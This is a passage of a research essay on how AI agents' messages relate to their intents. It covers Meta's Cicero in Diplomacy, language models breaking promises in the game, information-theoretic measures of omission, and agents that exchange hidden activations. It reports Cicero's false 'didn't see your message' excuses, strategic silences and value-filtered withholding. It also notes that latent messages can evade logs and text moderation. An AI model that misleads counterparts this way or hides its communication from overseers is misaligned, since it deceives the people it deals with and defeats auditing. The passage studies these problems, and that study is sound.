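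| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

The number of messages that didn't fit the plan fell from 30 to 21 and then to 9. The version given only the conversation had no access to a plan, so its 76% gives an idea of how often messages fit a plan without expressing it. This can happen because some plans are obvious and some messages commit the speaker to very little.

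Consistency is also a lenient standard. In another of the paper's examples, Cicero plays England and intends to put an army in Norway while moving aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. It mentions both moves to Germany, but asks Russia only, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" The model wrote an identical message to Russia when given an intent that left the Barents Sea alone. The message is consistent with both plans, so Russia can't tell from it which one England intends.

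Cicero's results don't show how much fidelity mattered. In simulated games against six copies of the full agent, a version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, close to the 14.3% of an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that simulated opponents are a poor test of dialogue. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 180 games between copies of Cicero. Agents that sent random messages from old games did about as well as agents that sent their own. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best form of communication added 0.2 over random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

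### The filters and what they let through

Even with an intent to follow, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense or contradicted the plan. The researchers trained 16 classifiers to recognize nonsense, partly on human messages they had corrupted, for instance by changing "Paris" to "Picardy". In tournament games, these classifiers rejected 53% of the language model's messages.

Another filter checked *intent correspondence*. A prediction model estimated the probability of Cicero's planned action twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the new message added. If the message made the planned action noticeably less likely, the program discarded it. "I'm pulling out of Belgium" would fail this test if Cicero planned to stay there.

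The researchers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from games against people, only 20 of which contradicted their intent. The filter caught 13 of the contradictions (65%) but also removed about 238 of the other messages (24%), so only about one in twenty of the discarded messages was a real contradiction. (The paper's main text gives 24% as the share of all messages, but with so few contradictions the difference is negligible.) The share of contradictions in the remaining messages fell from 2.0% to about 0.9%. The filter may have done worse on new messages, because the researchers set its threshold on these same ones.

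A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five further games found that most of the rejected messages didn't clearly contradict the intent, but that many were poor or empty anyway. The filter checked only Cicero's own action for the current turn, so a message could misstate what Cicero intended the recipient to do, or what it planned for next year, and still pass.

The *value filter* was meant to block messages that revealed too much, such as an accurate message about a coming attack, which would give the victim time to prepare. For each of eight candidate messages, the program predicted how the recipient would play after reading it, then estimated Cicero's expected score if it carried out its planned action. When the estimates differed enough, the program removed the three messages with the lowest estimates and picked one of the other five at random. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages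 in 127 situations, and where they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time.

One filter removed messages that conflicted with the plan, and the other removed messages that revealed too much of it. Together, they favored messages that were vague or mentioned only a harmless part of the plan. That is sensible for a player who is about to attack a neighbour, but a business might not want similar filters to push its agent to withhold information when negotiating with customers.

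Sometimes Cicero sent no message. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the agent. He recalls that when Cicero planned to turn on a player, it would generate honest messages, reject them all as strategically harmful and fall silent. The published value filter would have left five of eight candidate messages, so other filters may have contributed to the silence, or Zijlstra may be simplifying. Either way, the recipient got no warning, and there was no message for anyone to check.

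### What the intent could not express

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that a list of moves gave the planner little control over several ordinary uses of language. The planner couldn't decide to ask a question, explain a move, or reveal one fact while withholding another. Cicero's messages did contain questions and explanations, but the language model produced these by imitating human players. If Cicero wrote "I moved there because I was worried about Italy", there was no record of its reasons to check the sentence against.

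The researchers considered richer intents that would specify a tone, focus on particular moves or include third parties' moves. They decided against them because these features are harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose. Unusual combinations of features could also give the language model inputs unlike any in its training data.

The planner also accounted only for a message's effect on the current turn, not for whether another player would trust Cicero five turns later. Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for Cicero's honesty, that each lie makes the next one less believable, but Cicero could not have reasoned that way. It was honest about its moves mostly because the researchers chose to give the language model the real plan.

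### Checking promises against moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues later tested Cicero's promises in 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The humans knew they would face a program. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as truthful or a lie.

To compare words with moves, the researchers converted messages into *abstract meaning representations*, graphs that show who does what to whom. They trained a parser for this on 8,878 annotated passages from Diplomacy games. If Germany agrees to England's suggestion that it move to Sweden, the parser should produce a graph for a German move to Sweden. A program then looks for that move among Germany's final orders. In symbols, where *a* is the action that player *i* promised to player *j* and *A* is the set of *i*'s final orders:

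BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

A value of 1 means a broken commitment.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) |

By this count, people broke commitments to one another about twice as often as Cicero did to them. Yet the human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, and only 7.1% of the messages from other people.

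These suspicions are weak evidence about lying. Recipients marked 162 of the 2,276 messages between people as lies, but only five of those were ones the sender had admitted were false. The players also became good at recognizing Cicero during the game, and may have distrusted it because it was a program. Its vague messages and silences could have added to the distrust, though the study didn't test this.

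The detector made mistakes as well. When experts reviewed 4,792 messages, they judged 28 to be lies. The detector had flagged 20 of these and missed 8, and it had also flagged 19 messages that the experts considered honest. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were really lies, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of lies that it flagged, was 20/28, or 0.71. These figures allow a rough correction of Cicero's 53 flagged messages to people:

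53 × 0.51 / 0.71 ≈ 38

Multiplying by the precision removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds the expected misses. The result is 38 messages out of 6,960, or 0.55%.

The correction assumes that the detector was as accurate on Cicero's messages to people as on the whole sample, which included all kinds of senders. It also assumes that the experts were right, and that their category of "lie" matches the detector's category of "broken commitment", which is doubtful because an honest player can change plans. Even if all three assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only 28 lies. Setting both precision and recall to the ends of their 95% ranges gives estimates from about 23 to 66 messages.

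The same correction would lower the rate between people to 1.1%, so people would still break commitments twice as often as Cicero. That comparison could change if the parser handles messages from people and from Cicero differently. It sometimes invented a move when a player answered only "Sure", and people may write such short replies more often than Cicero does. It also misread conditions. When a player said he would retreat "if Serbia gets dislodged", the graph showed a promise to move to Serbia.

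The detector missed promises about alliances entirely. One human player, as Italy, deceived Turkey by agreeing to work together against Austria, but his message named no move that the detector could look for.

### Whether Cicero deceived

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues dispute this in their survey of AI deception. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one compares a message with Cicero's plan when it sent the message or with the move it finally made.

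The language model wrote each message from the action that Cicero planned to play at that moment. But according to the main text of the paper, Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero tells France that it will stay out of Burgundy, and plans to do so. Germany then proposes a joint attack, the planner calculates that the attack is worth more, and Cicero moves into Burgundy. France has relied on a plan that Cicero dropped, even though the message was true when Cicero sent it.

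Some engineering shortcuts made this more likely. To keep up with five-minute turns, the researchers ran each conversation on a separate machine and updated the orders on another. Only a message from the player in that conversation could interrupt its machine. They also reused an intent for several outgoing messages if nothing new had arrived. Cicero's messages to France could therefore fail to reflect what it had just agreed with Germany. The model that decided when to write didn't receive the intents as input, so a change of plan couldn't directly trigger a correction to France.

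As in the laptop sale, this is an unannounced change of plan, which isn't a lie under the traditional definition. People do it too. In one game that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, a player wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked the message as true and then moved the army to Edinburgh.

The value filter is harder to defend as honest. It predicted how the recipient would act after each message and removed those likely to make the recipient act against Cicero's interests. This can reasonably be compared to withholding information on purpose. But Diplomacy players expect their rivals to keep secrets, which weakens any charge of deception within the game.

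Zijlstra also describes false statements. After ignoring a player and making a move that the player disliked, Cicero would often open the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero had used it on them before. Zijlstra suspects that the language model had learned the line from people who wrote it after a silence. If so, the excuse didn't come from the planner. It is an addition, like the laptop seller's charger, and the correspondence filter couldn't check it because an intent contained only moves.

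"Largely honest" therefore fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its own current moves, judged by its plan at the time. The description doesn't cover Cicero's excuses and covers little of what it withheld. The 53 flagged messages can't show whether Cicero wrote honestly about its plans, because the formula compares words only with final orders. But Cicero stored its intents, and Wongkamjan and colleagues used those from before each negotiation to measure persuasion. Comparing each flagged message with the intent behind it would separate errors of wording from changes of plan.

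### Language models that play without a planner

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. They receive a description of the board, exchange messages and write their orders without a separate planner, so researchers can compare their promises only with the orders the models write.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025) made this comparison for four models, which each played France in eight games. One copy of the language model GPT-4o identified promises in the messages, and another judged whether the next orders fulfilled them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The share varied more by kind of promise than by model.

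| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of keeping promises and break the ones that would restrict them most. Incompetence could produce a similar pattern. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but it has to write a precise, legal order to support another unit. In the benchmark games, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and the researchers found that models without special training rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that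 sincerely meant to help but wrote an invalid order would appear to have broken its promise deliberately.

The judging is also uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, three runs of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate, with a kappa of 0.5. The runs could also share the same mistakes because they used the same model.

These models' rates are shares of promises, whereas Cicero's 0.76% is a share of all messages, including greetings and questions. We therefore can't conclude that the models break promises fifty times as often as Cicero. If one in twenty of Cicero's messages had contained a promise that the detector could check, its rate would have been about 15% of promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't give the actual number.

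*SPIN-Bench* (2025) seems to show much greater consistency, but it compares messages with the models' stated objectives instead of their orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet annotated 1,864 Diplomacy messages from several models, and the match rate was above 0.98 for every model. A model whose stated objective is to win Austria's trust can write messages that fit that objective and then attack Austria.

Few studies compare what players promise with the moves they then make. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of the work on language models in this game focuses on final results and neglects the negotiations. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) examines how the recipient of a proposal can judge it before anyone has moved. One of its baseline methods uses Cicero to predict the players' orders and compares them with the proposed actions. A mismatch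 may mean that a player is being deceptive or that Cicero has predicted the wrong move.

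## What a sentence leaves out and what the listener fills in

Counting slots or broken promises requires someone to list the parts of an intent and check each one. Information theory instead measures the loss by how uncertain the reader remains about the intent after reading the sentence.

### Counting the offer in bits

Let Z be the intent and U the utterance. The uncertainty about Z before any message arrives is its *entropy*, H(Z). If all the possible intents are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of their number, which is also how many well-chosen yes/no questions it would take to single one out. H(Z|U) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads the utterance. The difference is the *mutual information*, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines in this way:

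I(Z;U) = H(Z) − H(Z|U)

So I(Z;U) is the information that the sentence carries about the intent, and H(Z|U) is the information lost.

Suppose the laptop seller picks one of four prices and one of four deadline options, including "none", and also decides whether the buyer must collect the laptop and whether the offer is final.

| Part of the intent | Possible values | Bits | In the message |
|---|---|---|---|
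| Price | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Collection | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Deadline | 4 | 2 | no |
| Final or not | 2 | 1 | no |

That makes 64 possible offers, or 6 bits. "I could do 225 if you pick it up" specifies the price and the collection. Eight offers still fit, so the sentence conveys 3 of the 6 bits and loses the rest.

These figures assume that all the values are equally likely and independent. If sellers who come down to their lowest price usually mean it as a final offer, the buyer can infer something about finality from the price alone, and the bits can't simply be added. The sum also assumes that the seller never mentions deadlines. If the seller always mentioned a deadline when there was one, the buyer could infer from silence that there was none.

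Bits don't measure importance either. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warns against confusing information in this sense with meaning, since a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. The deadline counts for twice as many bits as finality only because it has more possible values. The promised charger isn't counted at all because Z doesn't include it.

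Occasional errors lose more information than their frequency suggests. Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. In the same way, an agent that confuses collection with delivery in 1% of its messages conveys about 0.92 bits each time it mentions the subject.

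An agent that confused them every time would still convey the full bit, because a reader who knew this could reverse the swap. Mutual information, like the reward in the button game, can therefore be as high for a private code as for ordinary English. It measures the most that a reader who knew the code could recover, but buyers read the message as English.

### Why rereading doesn't help

A buyer might paste the message into a powerful language model and ask for the deadline. Call the model's answer V. If the model has only the sentence to go on, then

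I(Z;V) ≤ I(Z;U)

This is the *data processing inequality*. In the laptop example, eight different offers lead to the same sentence, so a guess based on the sentence alone, even a random one, can't depend on which of the eight the seller had in mind.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that the inequality holds "in the absence of additional information sources". The mechanic who knows where the coupling nut goes has such a source, and so does a buyer who has read the original advertisement. The simplest source is the seller. Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the original and the received message and sends corrections over a second channel. He proved that this channel must have a capacity of at least H(Z|U) to remove nearly all the errors. For the laptop, H(Z|U) is three bits, so three yes/no answers from the seller would be enough.

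### How silence misleads

The loss is 3 bits only if the buyer treats all eight remaining offers as equally likely. But most people who read an offer that doesn't mention a deadline will conclude there isn't one.

Suppose the buyer gives "no deadline" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among Thursday, Friday and Saturday. Friday then gets 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The usual measure of how far a belief is from the truth is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth:

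−log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits for a buyer with no opinion
−log₂ 0.033 ≈ 4.9 bits for this buyer

This buyer is 2.9 bits further from the truth than a buyer with no opinion, even though the seller has written nothing false about the deadline.

Whether the buyer is reasoning badly depends on how often sellers set each deadline. If all four deadlines were equally common, the average surprisal under the buyer's belief would be 3.7 bits, compared with 2 bits if the buyer had no opinion. If nine sellers in ten set no deadline, the average is only about 0.6 bits and the buyer's habit is a good one. In that case, it is up to the unusual seller with a Friday deadline to mention it.

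### Why listeners read meaning into silence

Grice explained implicatures by the expectation that speakers cooperate by saying as much as the other person needs, keeping to the point and not saying what they believe to be false. If a seller doesn't mention a deadline, the buyer can infer that there isn't one, because a cooperative seller would have mentioned it.

The *Rational Speech Acts* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. It has three layers. A *literal listener* rules out whatever the sentence contradicts and otherwise keeps their prior beliefs P(z). A *speaker* prefers sentences that would lead this listener to the true intent. A *pragmatic listener* then works backwards from the speaker's choice. (The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.)

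Literal listener: L₀(z|u) ∝ P(z) if u is true of z, otherwise 0
Speaker: S(u|z) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(z|u) − cost(u)])
Pragmatic listener: L₁(z|u) ∝ P(z) · S(u|z)

The cost term covers length and effort, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the better sentence. In the laptop sale, suppose the price is settled, the four deadlines are equally likely and the cost term is zero. The seller can write "225", which is true whatever the deadline, or can add the day. If the deadline is Friday, the literal listener gives Friday a probability of 1/4 after reading "225" and 1 after reading "225 until Friday". With α = 1, the seller then picks the short version one time in five. A seller with no deadline can only use the short version.

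| | No deadline | Thursday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "225" | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that the seller writes only "225", α = 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "225", α = 1 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the seller writes only "225", α = 2.35 | 100% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "225", α = 2.35 | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

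The buyer who was 90% sure can therefore be that sure just by expecting sellers with deadlines to nearly always mention them, without already knowing how rare deadlines are.

A program can use the pragmatic listener to choose its wording. It calculates what the buyer would believe after each candidate sentence, scores how close that belief is to the intent, subtracts a penalty for the words used, and picks the sentence with the highest score. With a Friday deadline, plain "225" falls short by 4.9 bits, so the program would leave out "until Friday" only if the penalty for those two words were larger than that. A seller with no deadline would gain only 0.15 bits by saying so, and can leave it out.

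A dishonest seller can use the same calculation. If the seller wants the buyer to believe there is no deadline, saying only "225" achieves this with 90% success. Cicero's value filter also ranked messages by their predicted effect on the recipient, but it scored that effect by how well Cicero could expect to do, rather than by how accurate the recipient's beliefs would be.

The results depend heavily on which α the modeller chooses and which sentences the modeller lists as available to the speaker. The listener also has to expect cooperation, which is doubtful in bargaining. If the buyer thinks that sellers hide half of their deadlines, hearing "225" leaves only a 40% chance that the seller has no deadline.

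### Two messages are equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs

Comparing beliefs also lets us compare messages that have no words in common. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied small neural networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, the networks drive two cars that can't see each other and have to cross a junction without colliding. The cars might be reporting their positions or announcing when they enter the junction, and nobody can tell which from the numbers. Ordinary machine translation learns from texts paired with their translations, and none exist here.

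Andreas and colleagues instead look for the human phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a message m, a candidate translation m′ and a listener who already knows x, they compare the probabilities of each possible speaker state s:

D = Σ p(s|m,x) · log [ p(s|m,x) / p(s|m′,x) ]

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the two messages produce identical beliefs and grows as the beliefs become more different. The best translation has the lowest average D over the contexts in which the speakers use the messages.

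By this criterion, the agent's message about the laptop is a fairly good translation of an offer it didn't intend. Leaving the charger aside, the message is 0.15 bits away from "225 if you pick it up, no deadline", but 4.9 bits away from the intended offer, which was the same except that it lasted "until Friday".

A translator could instead try to match what the listener does. Andreas and colleagues show how that can go wrong with a game about three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked large or small to match the shape's size. The word "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief about a hexagon, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A translator designed only to produce the right action would therefore describe a hexagon as having few sides.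 Andreas and colleagues want people to understand the system as well as work with it, so they match beliefs.

They prove that this loses little reward if the match is close. In a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D), with D in natural-log units. An average D of 0.005 means a loss of at most 0.1. Above 0.5, the bound no longer rules out losing the entire reward. The missing Friday deadline gives a D of 3.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out a total loss for that buyer.

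Translation was much harder in the driving game than the theory suggests. Listeners had to pick which of two situations the speaker was in, so guessing would be right half the time. The networks were right 85% of the time when they listened to each other. A program fitted to human judgments stood in for human listeners, and it agreed with real people on 77% of these judgments. With messages translated by belief matching, the program was right 57% of the time about the networks' messages, and the networks were right 61% of the time about human messages. Choosing the phrase that people most often used in similar situations gave 45% in both directions. Belief matching clearly beat that baseline but recovered only a small part of what the networks told each other.

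### Which part of a plan to tell first

A speaker who can't say everything has to choose what goes first. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give a rule for robots that describe their plans. The robot holds two copies of the same probabilistic model, one with its own beliefs and plan and the other with its estimate of what an onlooker expects from it. It then looks for the statement that would bring the onlooker's copy closest to its own. For a statement o about the planned actions, the rule maximizes

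log P(o | the real plan) − log (average of P(o | plan) over the plans the onlooker considers possible)

Suppose the onlooker considers four plans equally likely and, for simplicity, that each plan either contains an action or doesn't. "I will go to the central corridor" fits all four plans, so it scores zero. "I will exit by the bottom door" fits two and scores one bit. "I will grab a red circle" fits only the real plan and scores two bits. An action outside the real plan scores minus infinity, so the rule never selects a false statement. The published algorithm tries every combination of a given number of actions, keeps the best one and puts its actions back into plan order.

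*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2022) tested its rule on ten people. They imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor, read its plan one action at a time and guessed which of three goals it had. Plans averaged about nine actions. When the most informative actions came first, people named the right goal 85% of the time after a fifth of the plan, or roughly two actions. To do as well, they needed half of the plan when it was told backwards and almost all of it when it was told in order. The evidence for the rule's advantage is weaker against the backward order (p = 0.04) than against the forward order (p = 0.0014). In automated tests on six planning problems, the backward order was just as informative for the first tenth of the plan. The last actions usually reveal the goal, and people can work out much of the rest from that.

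The rule would have changed the laptop message, which left out the Friday deadline. If the buyer starts out 90% sure that there is no deadline, the Friday deadline is the most informative item, at 4.9 bits. The price carries 2 bits, and the collection and the finality of the offer carry 1 bit each.

All of this requires a good estimate of what the listener expects, but Persiani and Hellström assume that the person knows the robot's model. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, tested such an estimate with a simulated agent that moves towards apples or pears while an observer sees only part of the field. The agent's program estimates which fruit the observer thinks the agent is after. The observer may be wrong if the agent first heads towards the apples and then turns away. The estimates matched people's answers in scenes where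 the movement looked purposeful.

### When leaving things out is right

The buyer can't act on an offer that mentions Friday but no price, however many bits the mention of Friday conveys. Maximizing information is therefore a poor goal for a speaker, and much of the lost information measured by H(Z|U) is better left unsaid.

Some of it makes no difference to the listener. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a theorem that measures the loss by what the missing information would have added to a prediction about the task. For the laptop, let Y be whatever the buyer has to get right, such as when to reply. The loss that matters is then

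I(Y; Z | U)

which is what the full intent would still tell the buyer about Y after reading the message. If the buyer is going to pay within the hour, the deadline doesn't matter and this loss is zero. If the buyer is waiting for payday on Monday, the deadline matters a great deal.

Shortening messages helps when the right parts are removed. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares ways of cutting down the messages that agents in a group receive. One of its tests, with 16 agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B, gave these results.

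| What the agents receive | Group accuracy | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard messages | 6% | 108,000 |
| A language model's summary | 3% | 75,000 |
| A random sample | 6% | 65,000 |
| Messages without duplicates | 81% | 66,000 |

The last two are almost the same length. Dropping repetitions greatly raised accuracy, while the summary was longer and did worse than no shortening.

Giving reasons can also do harm. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared a robot that told its partner what to do with one that explained the reasons for its actions. Commands worked best and kept people's trust, whereas many participants doubted that the robot's explanations were true. Nikolaidis and colleagues recommend giving reasons sparingly.

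The laptop's owner may have told the agent the lowest acceptable price, a home address and the reason for the sale. A message that revealed all three would have a high I(Z;U), but the owner would be unhappy with it. It makes more sense to split the intent into T, the part to tell, and K, the part to keep private. A good message keeps both H(T|U) and I(K;U) small. Sometimes these goals conflict. "225 is the lowest I can go" conveys that the offer is final but also gives away the minimum. Refusals also reveal private information. If the buyer knows that the agent accepts anything above its minimum, turning down 210 reveals that the minimum is at least 210.

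Tact also works by omission. A seller who answers a bid of 90 with "That's a bit below what I was hoping for" leaves out their full opinion of the bid to spare the buyer. This also weakens the refusal, and some buyers will come back with 95. When an agent replies this way, its designer has to decide whether it is keeping an opinion private or failing to deliver a refusal.

The formulas don't determine these decisions. An agent that puts the Friday deadline in K can satisfy both conditions and still mislead the buyer, so someone has to decide that terms binding the other side belong in T.

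### Agents that exchange hidden states

When both sides are programs, they don't have to use language. A language model that gives "225" a probability of 55% and "230" a probability of 40% sends only "225", and the receiving model can't tell that the choice was close. The sender could write that it was unsure, though such statements have their own problems ("How confidence and commitment change in the wording"). Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) liken turning activations into tokens to downsampling a recording, which keeps only some of its detail. In what they call a feasibility study, *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, they train agents to exchange activations directly.

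Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, calculate how much information text can carry. K tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most K·log₂ V bits, or about 1,101 bits for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. That is about 17 bits a token, so two agents with an agreed code could send the six-bit laptop offer in a single token. This limit therefore doesn't explain why the deadline was left out. It matters more for agents that pass on partly finished reasoning, where the sender may not know which details the receiver will need.

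*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, points out that, by the data processing inequality, a message M that an agent derives from its context C can't contain more information about the right answer than C does. The same limit applies to a hidden-state message, which is also derived from C. On this argument, one agent with all the information should do at least as well as a team. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for this: both sides get the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. Real models do get worse, and when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the single agent's context, the team did better.

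StateBridge works with agents that run on the same model. The sender writes its message as usual, but the receiver gets the final-layer activations from the last 64 tokens instead of the text. The receiver can't use these activations directly, because they differ from its normal input, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the activations are about 140 times as large as those lists. Peng and colleagues therefore rotate the activations to line up with the input lists for the same tokens, shrink them to the usual size and move each one 30% of the way towards the nearest real token. None of these steps requires training.

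*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS, a method in which agents pass on their *key-value cache*, the working memory that attention builds up in every layer. The paper tests it on mathematics, programming and science questions with a chain of four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge.

| Model | One agent | Team using text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
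|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |

StateBridge scored best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and test, and beat text by 3 to 4 points on average. It scored lower than text on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the two larger Qwen models. Some of the larger gains come from tests with few questions. One test, a 2024 mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so a lead of 6.6 points there means two more correct answers. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

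In a case study, Peng and colleagues asked the critic to restate the planner's medical plan from the activations alone. Given only the activations for the last 16 tokens, the critic mentioned *koilonychia*, or spoon-shaped nails, where the plan had "flat nails". Neither term appears in those 16 tokens. Peng and colleagues conclude that the activations carried more information than the words. But the tokens do include the name Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is a textbook sign of it, so the critic may have supplied the term from general knowledge.

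Higher scores don't show that the receiver used what the sender had worked out. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this for LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by replacing each message with one the sender had produced for a different problem. Any effect that remains can't come from information about the current problem. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with sending no message.

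| Model and test | Real message | Message about another problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

On MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, more than half of the 15-point gain remained when the message was about the wrong problem. Similarly, copies of Cicero did about as well in games with random old messages as with their own. The GSM8K figures come from only 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger, so the reversal between them may not be reliable. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* describes its transfer of working memory as lossless, and the copy may well be exact, but the receiver also has to use it.

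Zhang and Emu's results don't necessarily apply to StateBridge. Peng and colleagues replaced their activations with random noise, which cut Qwen3-4B's average from 82.4% to 48.8%. But noise is unlike anything the receiver normally gets, so this shows only that a bad input does damage. A well-formed message about another question would be a fairer comparison.

### Messages that people can't read

The main objection to hidden-state messages is that outsiders can't read them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by bystanders as one benefit of a shared language, and proposes that any new code agents use to communicate should have to pass one test, whether a person can audit it. Text-only moderation tools may also fail on hidden-state messages, a limitation *LatBridge* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

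*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which trains hidden channels between models that refine a whole text in steps, warns that the activations may contain sensitive information even though people can't read them. The owner's minimum price could reach another agent this way without appearing in any log. The paper hasn't yet compared its channels with text under matched conditions, so it can't show how much performance an operator would lose by requiring agents to use words.

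Translation by belief matching might make such messages readable, but in the driving game it was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Saving the text would only partly solve the problem. With StateBridge, the sender writes ordinary words before it sends its activations, and an operator could save them. But the receiver never sees those words, and the saved text would lack any extra information the activations carry. LatentMAS agents reason without writing words, so the operator has no text of their exchanges to save.

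## How a language model's intent forms before the words appear

Activations also matter when an agent works alone and writes ordinary English, since they may contain a choice that the agent hasn't yet put into words. It is also possible that the agent hasn't chosen yet. For example, a model selling the laptop could begin with "I could do", which fits any price, and settle on a figure only when the next token has to be a number.

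If something in the activations is an intent, a researcher should be able to predict later text from it, and changing it should change that text. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter test, in which the same internal pattern must also affect the words that lead up to the planned one. Its example is "accountant", which needs "an" before it. The paper finds that some models have a pattern for "accountant" that makes them write "an", and that removing the pattern changes what they write.

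### Predicting a reply before its first word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a model's reply from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. In one task, the model continued a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and the probe predicted which of four animals it would be. In another, the model explained its answer in one short sentence before choosing among five options, and the probe predicted the choice. The other probes predicted the reply's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a claim would match the facts.

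The probes beat chance on every task in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also beat chance on prompts from a different collection, but were less accurate. On the two tasks where the researchers applied the probes throughout the reply, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that the model outlines its reply, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the outline. But they had trained these probes on the ends of prompts, so the dip may only mean that the probes work less well in mid-sentence.

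Dong and colleagues didn't alter any activations, and they leave open whether the information influences the reply. Some of the information may only describe the prompt. For example, one test question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas". Activations that represent this question well also contain strong hints about its answer, which a probe could use even if the model hadn't chosen yet. The probe for correct answers has the same problem. It predicted better than chance whether a model would get a hard question right, but models don't plan to get questions wrong, so the probe was presumably detecting difficulty or uncertainty.

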